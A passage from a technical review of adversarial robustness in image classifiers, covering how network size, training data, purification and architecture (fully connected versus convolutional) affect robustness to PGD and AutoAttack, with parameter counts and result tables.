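| 200,000 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

These numbers are only indicative. They leave out C and the logarithmic factors, so 15.3 is not an estimate of any network's Lipschitz constant. They also depend heavily on the choice of d, and nobody knows the right noise level for MNIST. The law uses ℓ2 distances and accuracy on training images, while the experiments measured accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks. Bubeck and Sellke call their own comparison "highly speculative".

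Comparing two networks on the same data is a little safer, because C largely cancels. The large CIFAR-10 network in the 2021 experiment has over two hundred times as many parameters as the small one, so its lower bound on L is about one-fifteenth as large. Yet the two networks had nearly the same accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. This is consistent with the law, which limits how smooth a network can be but doesn't guarantee that training will make it that smooth. The law also applies only to networks that fit their training labels closely. A small network that fits its labels less well can fall outside the law, but its clean accuracy would also tend to be lower.

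Bubeck and Sellke suggest that early stopping could avoid the need for a large network in the same way, by ending training before the network fits the noise. But they prove that distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one, can improve the trade-off only by a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

Much of the predicted network size depends on the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and gets a weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, of order √(n/p) for n training examples and p parameters, so about n parameters may be enough. For MNIST, that is 60,000 parameters instead of 47 million.

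Lipschitz constants are also an awkward measure for classifiers, because multiplying all the class scores by ten makes L ten times larger without changing any label. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, instead use the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary. Under isoperimetry and some further conditions, they prove that when d is large, a classifier that fits noisy training data closely can have an average distance of at most order √(p/(nd)). A robust fit therefore again takes about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance grew with network width, although they used ordinary training. They leave open whether real images satisfy isoperimetry and whether having enough parameters is sufficient for robustness.

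### Robustness on new images

A network that is robust on its training images may still fail on new ones. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that robustness on new images can require a much larger network. If the classes are well separated and the perturbation budget is small enough, a ReLU network with about Nd parameters can robustly classify N training points of dimension d. The size needed for robust accuracy on new points can grow exponentially with d, even when the two classes are linearly separable.

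To prove this, they place a grid of points on a plane through the middle of the input space and give each point an arbitrary label. They then move each point slightly above or below the plane, depending on its label. The plane separates the classes, but an attacker can push every point back onto it. A robust classifier must therefore encode the arbitrary label of each grid point, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with d.

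The last step uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. This number grows only polynomially with the number of parameters in ordinary networks, so labelling exponentially many points in every possible way requires exponentially many parameters. Li and colleagues write that their proof formalises the "folklore" that adversarial training needs a more complicated boundary.

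Labels of photographs follow regular patterns, unlike arbitrary labels on a grid. Li and colleagues show that if the data lies on a surface with only k dimensions, the required network size is roughly exponential in k instead of d. They cite an estimate that k is about 10 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. But this lower bound is also for the hardest data on such a surface, so it doesn't give the size needed for handwritten digits.

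More recent work has not closed the gap between fitting training data and being robust on new data. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) shows that when robust fitting is much harder than ordinary fitting, either robust accuracy has an upper limit, which may be low, or robustness on the training data does not carry over to new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the Lipschitz constant L to robust generalisation for any distribution of data. Their main lower bound on L is of order n^(1/d) and does not depend on the number of parameters. For MNIST's n and d, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the bound gives almost no guidance on how large a network should be.

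### Theory in which extra parameters hurt

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) define a classifier as robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and keeps the same label under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. They call the share of images that meet the second condition "perturbation stability", and argue that a wider network can be more accurate but less stable.

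Wu and colleagues analyze a fully connected network that is H layers deep and m units wide, with weights still close to their random starting values. They prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH). They offer this as the reason wider networks are less stable, but an upper limit that rises with width doesn't prove that the gradient itself rises. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 are better evidence, since wider networks did have larger gradients. But when they gave stability more weight in the training loss, the widest networks became the most robust.

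This is compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which limits how smooth a network of a given size can be. Wu and colleagues' bound instead limits how steep a network can become near its starting weights. A large network may therefore be capable of more robustness than its training produces.

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) has a stronger negative result for a simpler model, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the second learns. The paper derives an exact formula for the error under attack as the numbers of examples, input values and parameters grow in proportion. It finds that having far more parameters than examples can make an adversarially trained network less robust on new data. The fixed first layer is a serious limitation, because Allen-Zhu and Li's robust network depends on adversarial training changing its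 features, and the features in this model can't change.

Fitting noise may harm robustness more than width does. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies extremely wide networks on regression problems, where the target is a number instead of a class. With early stopping, the networks' error under attack shrinks at the best rate that any method can guarantee. If they instead fit every noisy training value exactly, using the smallest possible weights, that error grows without limit. These results assume infinite width and features that don't change during training. They are consistent with Rice and colleagues' finding that robust accuracy peaks partway through adversarial training.

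*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that experiments on networks without adversarial training also disagree about whether larger networks are more robust. Larger networks were more robust in its own tests, and it found no sign that failed attacks had caused this result.

### Whether a purifier escapes the bounds

The theorems on robust classifiers also apply to purification, because they are about the function from input to label, and a purifier and classifier together form one such function, h(x) = f(π(x)). If no function of a certain size can be robust on a task, then no purifier and classifier with that combined size can be either. This is an inference from the theorems, since the papers that prove them do not discuss purifiers of the kind Shi and colleagues built. Nakkiran comes closest, by asking whether pre-processing can always make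 a simple classifier robust. The task with the hard function g shows that it can't, because any pre-processing that recovers the label has to compute g.

In the three-point example, purification shifts the added complexity from the classifier to the purifier. Suppose a purifier moves every input to the nearest of the three original points in ℓ∞ distance. An input in A's box is within 0.4 of A's point and at least 0.6 from both B points, so it moves to A's point. Inputs in the B boxes return to their own points in the same way, and the line x₂ = 0.25 then labels all these inputs correctly. The line has only 3 parameters, but the purifier stores three points, or 6 numbers. The total is 9, the same as for the network with two hidden units. The exact match is a coincidence, but the purifier has to provide the nonlinearity that the linear classifier lacks.

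The exponential bound of Li and colleagues also applies to a feed-forward purifier followed by a feed-forward classifier, because the two together form a longer feed-forward network. The bound holds for any family of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

In their bound, Bubeck and Sellke count a weight once even if the network uses it many times, so a purifier that repeats the same computation adds depth without adding parameters. SOAP does this by running the classifier's own encoder again at each step. For a network with D layers, the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which permits a smaller Lipschitz constant in deeper networks. Most of this reduction disappears if the weight matrices stay moderate in size. SOAP also uses the sign function, which jumps from −1 to +1, so the purifier and classifier together may have no finite Lipschitz constant.

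The version by von Berg and colleagues fits better, because it allows jumps and depends on the logarithm of the number of functions in the family. A deterministic defence with p parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can compute at most 2^(32p) different functions, however often it repeats its steps. Repetition therefore does not avoid the theorem's bound, provided the other assumptions hold. Purifiers that add random noise to each input would need a separate argument, since these theorems treat the classifier as a fixed function.

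A purifier can still make a small classifier robust when the classifier could not be robust alone. In Nakkiran's easier task, rounding needs no trained parameters because its designer knows that every clean value is +1 or −1. A purifier for photographs could supply knowledge about clean images that a small classifier cannot store, but it would usually have to store that knowledge in its own parameters. SOAP can add little such knowledge, since its guidance comes from the small network it is defending. Its lead on the small MNIST network is not evidence that it escapes the bounds, because the bounds assume an adaptive attack.

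## What adversarial training gains as networks grow

Experiments show better than the theorems how much adversarial training gains from a larger network. On photographs, larger networks keep more of their clean accuracy. Their robust accuracy rises slowly with size and depends at least as much on the number of training images. Some very small networks learn nothing from adversarial training.

### The first capacity experiment

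Mądry and colleagues started with a CNN for MNIST that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained networks of each size on ordinary digits, on digits attacked with FGSM, and on digits attacked with PGD. Four doublings give the network used for their main MNIST results, with 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units. Most of the parameters are in the fully connected layer, so each doubling multiplies the total by about four, from roughly 13,000 in the smallest network to just over 3 million in the main one. The loss on PGD-attacked digits fell as the networks grew.

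For CIFAR-10 they compared only two networks, a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. A hand count of the main weights gives about 0.46 million parameters for the narrow network and 46 million for the wide one. The table shows the percentage of test images each network classified correctly. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
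|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary training | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Narrow, FGSM training | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Narrow, PGD training | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide, FGSM training | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

With PGD training, using a hundred times as many parameters raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under PGD attack by only 2.1 points. Under attack, the wide network kept 52% of its clean accuracy, slightly less than the smaller network's 55%. The 2021 experiment produced similar results on CIFAR-10.

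Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary images less in the larger network. PGD training lowered this clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 points in the wide one. Shi and colleagues, a different team using different networks, reported clean accuracies that follow the same pattern.

As in the 2021 experiment, extra parameters did not make up for training with FGSM, and both FGSM-trained networks scored zero under PGD. With ordinary training, the wider network was slightly more robust, but not enough to be useful.

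Mądry and colleagues also found that attacks transferred less well between larger networks. When they attacked a PGD-trained network with images made on an independently trained copy, the narrow network classified 57.7% of the images correctly and the wide one 64.2%. Most of this gain also reflects better accuracy on clean images, since each network kept about 73% of its clean accuracy under this attack.

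### Networks that give every image the same label

PGD training left the smallest MNIST networks predicting the same digit for every image, although ordinary training made networks of the same size accurate. According to Mądry and colleagues, a network with so little capacity has to give up performance on ordinary images to gain any robustness.

The training loss can encourage this outcome. If a network ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, and no attack can raise it. A network that uses the image may have a much lower loss on clean digits but a loss above 2.30 on attacked ones. Adversarial training counts only the attacked digits, so it then favours the network that ignores the image. To do better, a network has to be accurate and robust enough to keep its loss below 2.30 under attack.

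There are two ways a small network could miss that target. It may be unable to represent a robust classifier, or it may be able to represent one that training fails to find. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these, but a closer look at the large MNIST network suggests that the second is possible. After PGD training, that network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. The layer had become three copies of

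ReLU(αx − β)

with different constants α and β. This function outputs zero for any pixel value x that is low enough, so small changes to a dark pixel have no effect on the next layer. It does roughly what rounding does in Nakkiran's easier task. A first layer with four filters would have had room for all three copies.

The later layers may still need to be large. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled the network on every test image. But if training fails in some small networks, a better training procedure might fix this without adding parameters.

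### A formula for network size and data

Two CIFAR-10 networks are too few to show a trend. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make the rest. They measured each generator's quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which is lower when the synthetic images are statistically closer to real ones. Almost every image appeared only once in training.

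TRADES, the version of adversarial training used in these experiments, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions. With ten PGD steps per image, each training step took about nine times the computation of an ordinary one.

Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula to the loss on test images:

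L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, they estimated A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Lower-quality images change B and E, which are about 7.5 and 0.56 with their best generator.

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. Each doubling of the network's size shrinks the first term by about 15%, and each doubling of the dataset shrinks the second by about 15%. E is the loss that remains no matter how large the network and dataset become.

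A second fit converts loss into accuracy under a forty-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

Each 0.1 of loss therefore costs about 7.5 points of accuracy. Putting the two formulas together shows roughly how many points a network loses for being too small, or for seeing too few images from the best generator:

| Limit | Share of the loss | Accuracy lost, in points |
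|---|---|---|
| 6 million parameters | 0.158 | 12 |
| 53 million parameters | 0.094 | 7 |
| 316 million parameters | 0.061 | 5 |
| 5 million images | 0.217 | 16 |
| 100 million images | 0.109 | 8 |

Making the network 53 times larger raises accuracy by about 7 points, and making the dataset 20 times larger raises it by about 8. With unlimited perfect images and an infinitely large network, the only remaining loss would be E = 0.48, which converts to an accuracy of about 90%. With images from the best generator, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 84%.

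The formula probably predicts too low a loss for small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded networks with under 100 million parameters from the fit if they had trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks did not fit the larger datasets well. For example, the 6-million-parameter network had a higher loss than the formula predicts when it trained on a lot of data. This is some of the best evidence for the capacity explanation, since these networks had plenty of images but could not make full use of them. However, including the omitted results changed the fitted numbers only slightly.

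All eight networks were larger than the small ones in the earlier experiments. Extended to those smaller sizes, the formula would predict a gain of about 15 points between the two CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, and about 20 points between the two in the 2021 experiment. The measured changes under PGD were a gain of 2.1 points and a loss of 0.6 points, respectively. One likely reason for the difference is that the formula is meant for training with a steady supply of new images, whereas those teams trained repeatedly on the same 50,000, which encourages robust overfitting.

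### A smaller network with more images

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget must train a larger network on fewer images. Since α and β are nearly equal, the formula implies that as the budget increases, the best network size and the best dataset size grow at about the same rate. By this standard, earlier teams trained networks that were too large on too few images.

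Bartoldson and colleagues tested this prediction with the training budget of the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters that scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. Following the formula, they used the same budget to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images. This smaller network scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, with 93.11% clean accuracy. Larger networks trained with the same budget did worse.

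The winning network was also deeper and narrower than the old one, so the test changed more than the number of parameters. The test still shows that a classifier can have less than a third as many parameters and be slightly more robust. A developer can also make the network smaller than the formula recommends. Halving the recommended size requires only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, and the resulting classifier runs faster.

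The best network size grew with the budget. The team's most robust network was a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million synthetic images, about 300 million of them distinct. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy this way would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

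Human accuracy on attacked images is also about 90%. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network, and were often wrong too. If people would label all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced something that looked like another class. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

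This agreement between people and the formula is suggestive, but three colleagues are a very small sample. The attack also targeted the network, so 90.46% is weak evidence of how well people would resist an attack designed for them. Still, no number of parameters should be expected to fix all of the remaining errors.

### How slowly extra computation pays

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already found that robustness grows slowly. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with 36 million to 266 million parameters, and varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the network saw a million synthetic images as well as the real ones. For the best networks at each level of computation, they fitted

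accuracy = C · (computation)^0.01

where accuracy is measured under AutoAttack. An exponent this small means that doubling the computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.007, which turns 60% into 60.4%. A hundred times the computation would turn it into about 63%.

Starting from 10²¹ operations, the later formula predicts a gain of about 2.5 points from ten times the computation, if the network and the dataset grow in the best proportion. The curve from Debenedetti and colleagues predicts only about 1.4 points from the same tenfold increase, starting from 60%. Data may explain much of the difference, because their networks never had more than a million synthetic images. In both studies, progress by scaling alone takes a very large amount of computation, but the studies aren't fully independent, since Bhavya Kailkhura worked on both.

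Debenedetti and colleagues also found that they could predict a network's robust accuracy from its training recipe. The most useful predictors were whether training used synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters. Without synthetic images, the loss and whether the trainers averaged the weights over time made a large difference. Those choices mattered less, and network size mattered more, when training included synthetic images. This fits the idea that extra parameters help mainly when there is enough data to train them.

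In the same study, the team tried to reproduce a published WRN-70-16 with a reported AutoAttack accuracy of 63.58%, but reached only 59.92% despite carefully checking their code and settings. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their own curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Small differences between networks of different sizes from different papers can therefore reflect training details more than size.

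### Where extra size stops helping

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) varied network size and data separately. They made several versions of each dataset. They blurred MNIST digits to make their pixel values more like those of photographs, and pushed CIFAR-10 pixel values towards 0 and 1 to make them more like those of digits. People could still recognise the objects. They then trained new networks on each version.

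The MNIST experiments used a small CNN called LeNet-5, with between one eighth and four times the usual number of channels. With ordinary training, even the narrowest network was as accurate as the others. With PGD training, accuracy rose with width up to the usual size. Networks wider than that were more robust on the training digits but not on new ones.

The CIFAR-10 versions gave a similar result. Ding and colleagues tried wide residual networks at a quarter, one and four times the base width. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising with width, while robust accuracy on the test images levelled off at the base width. More training images helped, and the benefit had not levelled off at the full 50,000, whereas on MNIST the benefit levelled off at 27,000.

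Changing the pixels affected robust accuracy far more than changing the network did. Ding and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 43.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10. When they pushed the pixel values strongly towards 0 and 1 and retrained a network of the same size, robust accuracy rose to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. A network that is too small for one set of images may therefore be large enough for another set showing the same objects, so any estimate of how many parameters adversarial training needs should be given for a specific dataset.

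Some of these plateaus may come from robust overfitting, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also shows in a ResNet-18. Wider networks reached higher peak robustness in tests by Rice and colleagues, so comparing large and small networks only at the end of training may underestimate the large ones.

A larger network may also need different settings. The widest networks of Wu and colleagues, for example, needed a heavier weight on stability. Experimenters who tune the settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one may wrongly conclude that size doesn't help.

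It is less clear where in a network extra parameters help most. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) cites separate studies of image classifiers in which more layers and wider layers each improved robustness. Changing a network's design can also help a little. Bartoldson and colleagues report that Peng and colleagues raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07% in 2023 by modifying the wide residual network.

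### The current records

RobustBench now has higher scores than the 73.71% of 2024. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. These had the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets:

| Dataset | Budget | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
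| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 |

All three networks use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. The CIFAR-10 network has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' 366-million-parameter network and is about 1.6 points more robust. The CIFAR-100 network has the 267-million-parameter design. Swin-L is the large version of the Swin transformer, whereas the other two are residual CNNs. The ImageNet score isn't directly comparable with the others because its budget is half as large.

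The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these are the best results on RobustBench and not necessarily the best anywhere.

The CIFAR-10 record for AutoAttack accuracy has risen about 31 points since 2017, from the 44% that Debenedetti and colleagues give for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained. Size accounts for little of this gain, since by the fitted formula, growing from 46 million to 366 million parameters adds less than 3 points. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, and synthetic data was probably one of the most important.

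Adversarial training still lowers the accuracy of large networks on clean images. Bunzel found that the record holders were less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifiers, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points on ImageNet. Those ordinary classifiers have different designs, which accounts for part of the gap. Where Bunzel could compare adversarial and ordinary training on the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

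### Language models

Language models show a similar tension between size and computation. Howe and colleagues trained models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. They attacked the models by adding a short string of text, chosen using gradients, to the end of each input. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust, and on the spam task one with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example took so much more computation that smaller models reached the same level with less computation overall. At every size tested, attackers could keep their success rate constant by increasing their computation more slowly than the defender did, although the attackers'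 advantage shrank as the models grew.

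## Fully connected and convolutional networks under adversarial training

In the 2021 experiment on MNIST, PGD training gave the CNN 36 points more accuracy under PGD attack than the FCN. Shi and colleagues attribute the FCN's poor result to its lack of parameters. But the two networks also differ in how their units are connected and how they were trained, and any of these differences could have produced the gap.

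### The sizes of the two MNIST networks

The FCN has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. The CNN has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and then a fully connected layer of 128 units. Its filters move two pixels at a time (a stride of two), so each convolutional layer roughly halves the image's width and height. The paper's appendix doesn't give the padding at the edges, which determines whether the fully connected layer reads maps of 7 by 7 or 6 by 6 values. A hand count gives these totals:

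| Layer | FCN | CNN, padded | CNN, unpadded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 200,960 | 320 | 320 |
| Second hidden layer | 32,896 | 18,496 | 18,496 |
| Third hidden layer | none | 401,536 | 295,040 |
| Output layer | 1,290 | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Batch normalisation | none | 384 | 384 |
| Total | 235,146 | 422,026 | 315,530 |

The CNN therefore has either 34% or 79% more parameters than the FCN. That is a small difference to explain a 36-point gap, especially since the large CIFAR-10 network in the same paper had over a hundred times as many parameters as the small one and was no more robust after PGD training.

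However, the CNN that Shi and colleagues trained may have been larger than the one they describe. They write that it has the same architecture as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, but the layers they list don't match. The earlier network shrinks the image with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 square, and its fully connected layer has 1,024 units instead of 128. It has just over 3 million parameters, about 14 times as many as the FCN. If Shi and colleagues trained that network, size becomes a more plausible explanation. Their CNN scored 93.22% under forty-step PGD, and Mądry and colleagues reported 93.2%, but much smaller CNNs can score about the same, so the match doesn't establish which network they used.

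### Differences in training

Both networks trained on the same attack, with forty steps and a budget of 0.3, and in batches of 128 digits. The other settings differed:

| Setting | FCN | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.5 after each hidden layer | none |
| Batch normalisation | none | after two of the three hidden layers |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Passes through the training digits | 100 | 200 |

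Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training, here with probability one half, so the FCN had about 128 active units in its first layer and 64 in its second on a typical training step. Dropout is used to reduce overfitting, but this FCN seems to have underfit. It classified 98.10% of clean digits correctly after ordinary training and only 76.82% after PGD training. The lower learning rate and shorter training may also have left it fitting the attacked digits poorly. Shi and colleagues don't report its accuracy on attacked training digits, which would have shown whether it fit them poorly.

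There is little direct evidence on how much the dropout mattered. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) found that dropout made a fully connected network somewhat more robust on MNIST, though its robustness was still weak. That test used ordinary rather than adversarial training, and the network with dropout had hidden layers twice as wide as the one without.

A fair comparison would tune the settings separately for each kind of network. Giving both networks identical settings wouldn't necessarily have been fairer. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, transformers lost accuracy when the researchers trained them adversarially with the techniques that worked for CNNs, so they changed the training procedure.

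### Thresholding pixels

Convolution also has an advantage on MNIST. The robust network that Mądry and colleagues inspected used its first layer only to threshold pixels, and a second network trained from different random weights did the same. *A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar pattern in LeNet, where adversarial training shrank most of the first-layer weights and left a few large ones.

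Thresholding works because most of the pixels are nearly black or white. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of MNIST pixel values are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1. For a budget of 0.3, two ReLU units per pixel are enough to compute

t(x) = ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7)

An attacker can raise a pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, where t is still 0. The attacker can lower a pixel from 1 to no less than 0.7, and t is 0.4 everywhere between 0.7 and 1. For purely black and white pixels, the next layer therefore receives the same values with or without the attack. The attack can change that layer's input only through the gray pixels, which are about a tenth of the total.

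With a stride of one, a CNN can threshold all 784 pixels using a single 3-by-3 filter, which has 10 parameters. The CNN in the 2021 appendix has a stride of two, so a filter with one non-zero weight reads only a quarter of the pixels, and each threshold would need four of the network's 32 filters.

To threshold every pixel once, a fully connected layer needs a separate unit for each of the 784 pixels. Each unit has 784 weights and a bias, even if all but one of the weights are zero, so the layer has 615,440 parameters, more than two and a half times as many as the whole FCN. The FCN's first layer has 256 units, about one for every three pixels.

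One unit can't threshold three pixels at once. If it adds up their values, an attacker can raise the sum to 0.9 when all three are black and lower it to 0.7 when one is white, so no threshold separates the two cases. The unit can still tell three black pixels from three white ones, whose sum never falls below 2.1. The FCN could therefore learn a coarser version of thresholding, and it could ignore the edges of the image, which rarely contain ink. Having too few units makes robustness harder for an FCN to achieve but doesn't rule it out.

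A thresholding layer is a purifier because it removes the perturbation from the image before the later layers classify it. Adversarial training can produce such a layer without a model of clean digits. On MNIST, comparing adversarial training with purification is therefore partly comparing a purifier inside the CNN with one in front of it. In the main tests of the 2021 paper, the attacks on the adversarially trained CNN had to get through its first layer, whereas the attacks on SOAP were designed without taking its purifier into account.

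Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, tested thresholding directly. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST CNN with two fixed thresholds, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). The new network needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, it came close to the best robustness then known even with ordinary training. (Mądry and colleagues had no such luck when they built robust features into a network by hand, perhaps because their budget was 0.3.)

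Network size does not easily explain this result. As Schmidt and colleagues point out, the original network could have learned these filters, and fixing them "only decreases the capacity of the model". The network became more robust because the change suited the data.

Their theory leads to the same conclusion. One model is much like Nakkiran's easier task, with d binary pixels that are each only weakly correlated with the class. A linear classifier needs roughly √d training examples to be robust on this data, but one example is enough if the classifier thresholds the pixels first. In a second model, where the pixel values vary continuously around the class pattern, every method needs roughly √d examples. Photographs are more like the second model in how their pixel values vary, and applying fixed thresholds to CIFAR-10 images made no significant difference.

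Thresholding also makes MNIST an unusually easy test. A toy model in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) resists ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.5 because it thresholds its inputs, but it gives the same label to some pairs of images that people label differently.

None of these papers inspected the weights of a PGD-trained FCN. Convolutional networks have been observed to learn pixel thresholds, but the idea that the 2021 FCN did badly because it had too few units to do the same is an inference from the arithmetic.

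### FCNs and CNNs of similar size

Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) trained FCNs and CNNs of much closer sizes in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*. They used certified training, which computes a region guaranteed to contain every output the network could give for an attacked image, and trains the network to keep that whole region within the correct class. They then measured accuracy under PGD.

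| Dataset and budget | Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | FCN | 119,910 | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small CNN | 89,606 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Larger CNN | 1,974,762 | 97.0 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FCN | 348,710 | 33.5 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small CNN | 125,318 | 42.6 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Larger CNN | 2,466,858 | 46.0 | 34.2 |

On MNIST, the FCN had a third more parameters than the small CNN but scored 20 points lower under PGD. A CNN with 22 times as many parameters as the small one scored only 1.6 points higher. The small CNN did as well under PGD as the 2021 CNN, with well under half the parameters of the 2021 FCN. So a network doesn't need more parameters than the 2021 FCN had to be robust on MNIST.

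The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. The small CNN again beat a larger FCN, but both kept about 71% of their clean accuracy under attack. On photographs, convolution seems to have helped the network recognise objects in general, with no extra benefit against the attack. This is consistent with the failure of fixed thresholds on CIFAR-10.

Certified training may have put the FCN at a disadvantage, because the computed region can become much too large as it passes through a deep network. The FCN's parameter count implies five hidden layers of 100 units, while the small CNN has three. However, the larger CNN has six hidden layers and did well. The FCN's first layer was also less than half as wide as the one in 2021, which would make thresholding even harder.

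*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) has results for ordinary PGD training. Its fully connected network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units and about 814,000 parameters on MNIST, and its convolutional network was much smaller. The researchers attacked a thousand test images each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and a dataset of German traffic signs.

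| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | FCN, robust | CNN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Traffic signs | 4/255 | 65.5 | 70.5 |

The CNN was more robust on all three datasets. On MNIST, the two networks had almost the same clean accuracy, 99.1% and 99.2%, so the gap in robustness wasn't due to the FCN being worse at recognising digits. The FCN had enough hidden units to threshold every pixel, but only one hidden layer. If it had used those units for thresholding, it would have had only a linear classifier left to recognise the digit.

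The CNN's advantage was less consistent against ℓ2 attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the CNN led by less than a point on MNIST and trailed by half a point on Fashion-MNIST. On traffic signs, with a budget of 0.2, it led by nine points.

Convolution doesn't guarantee success, however. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes PGD training on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, for CNNs of several sizes. One had convolutional layers with 8 and 16 filters and a fully connected layer of 256 units. If pooling halves the image's width and height twice, this CNN has about 200,000 parameters, slightly fewer than the 2021 FCN. After PGD training, it gave every digit the same label, whereas the FCN reached 57% accuracy under attack. The small CNN of Mirman and colleagues succeeded with fewer than half as many parameters. Their training schemes generally start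 with a tiny budget and increase it gradually, which may have prevented this collapse.

### Matched comparisons on larger photographs

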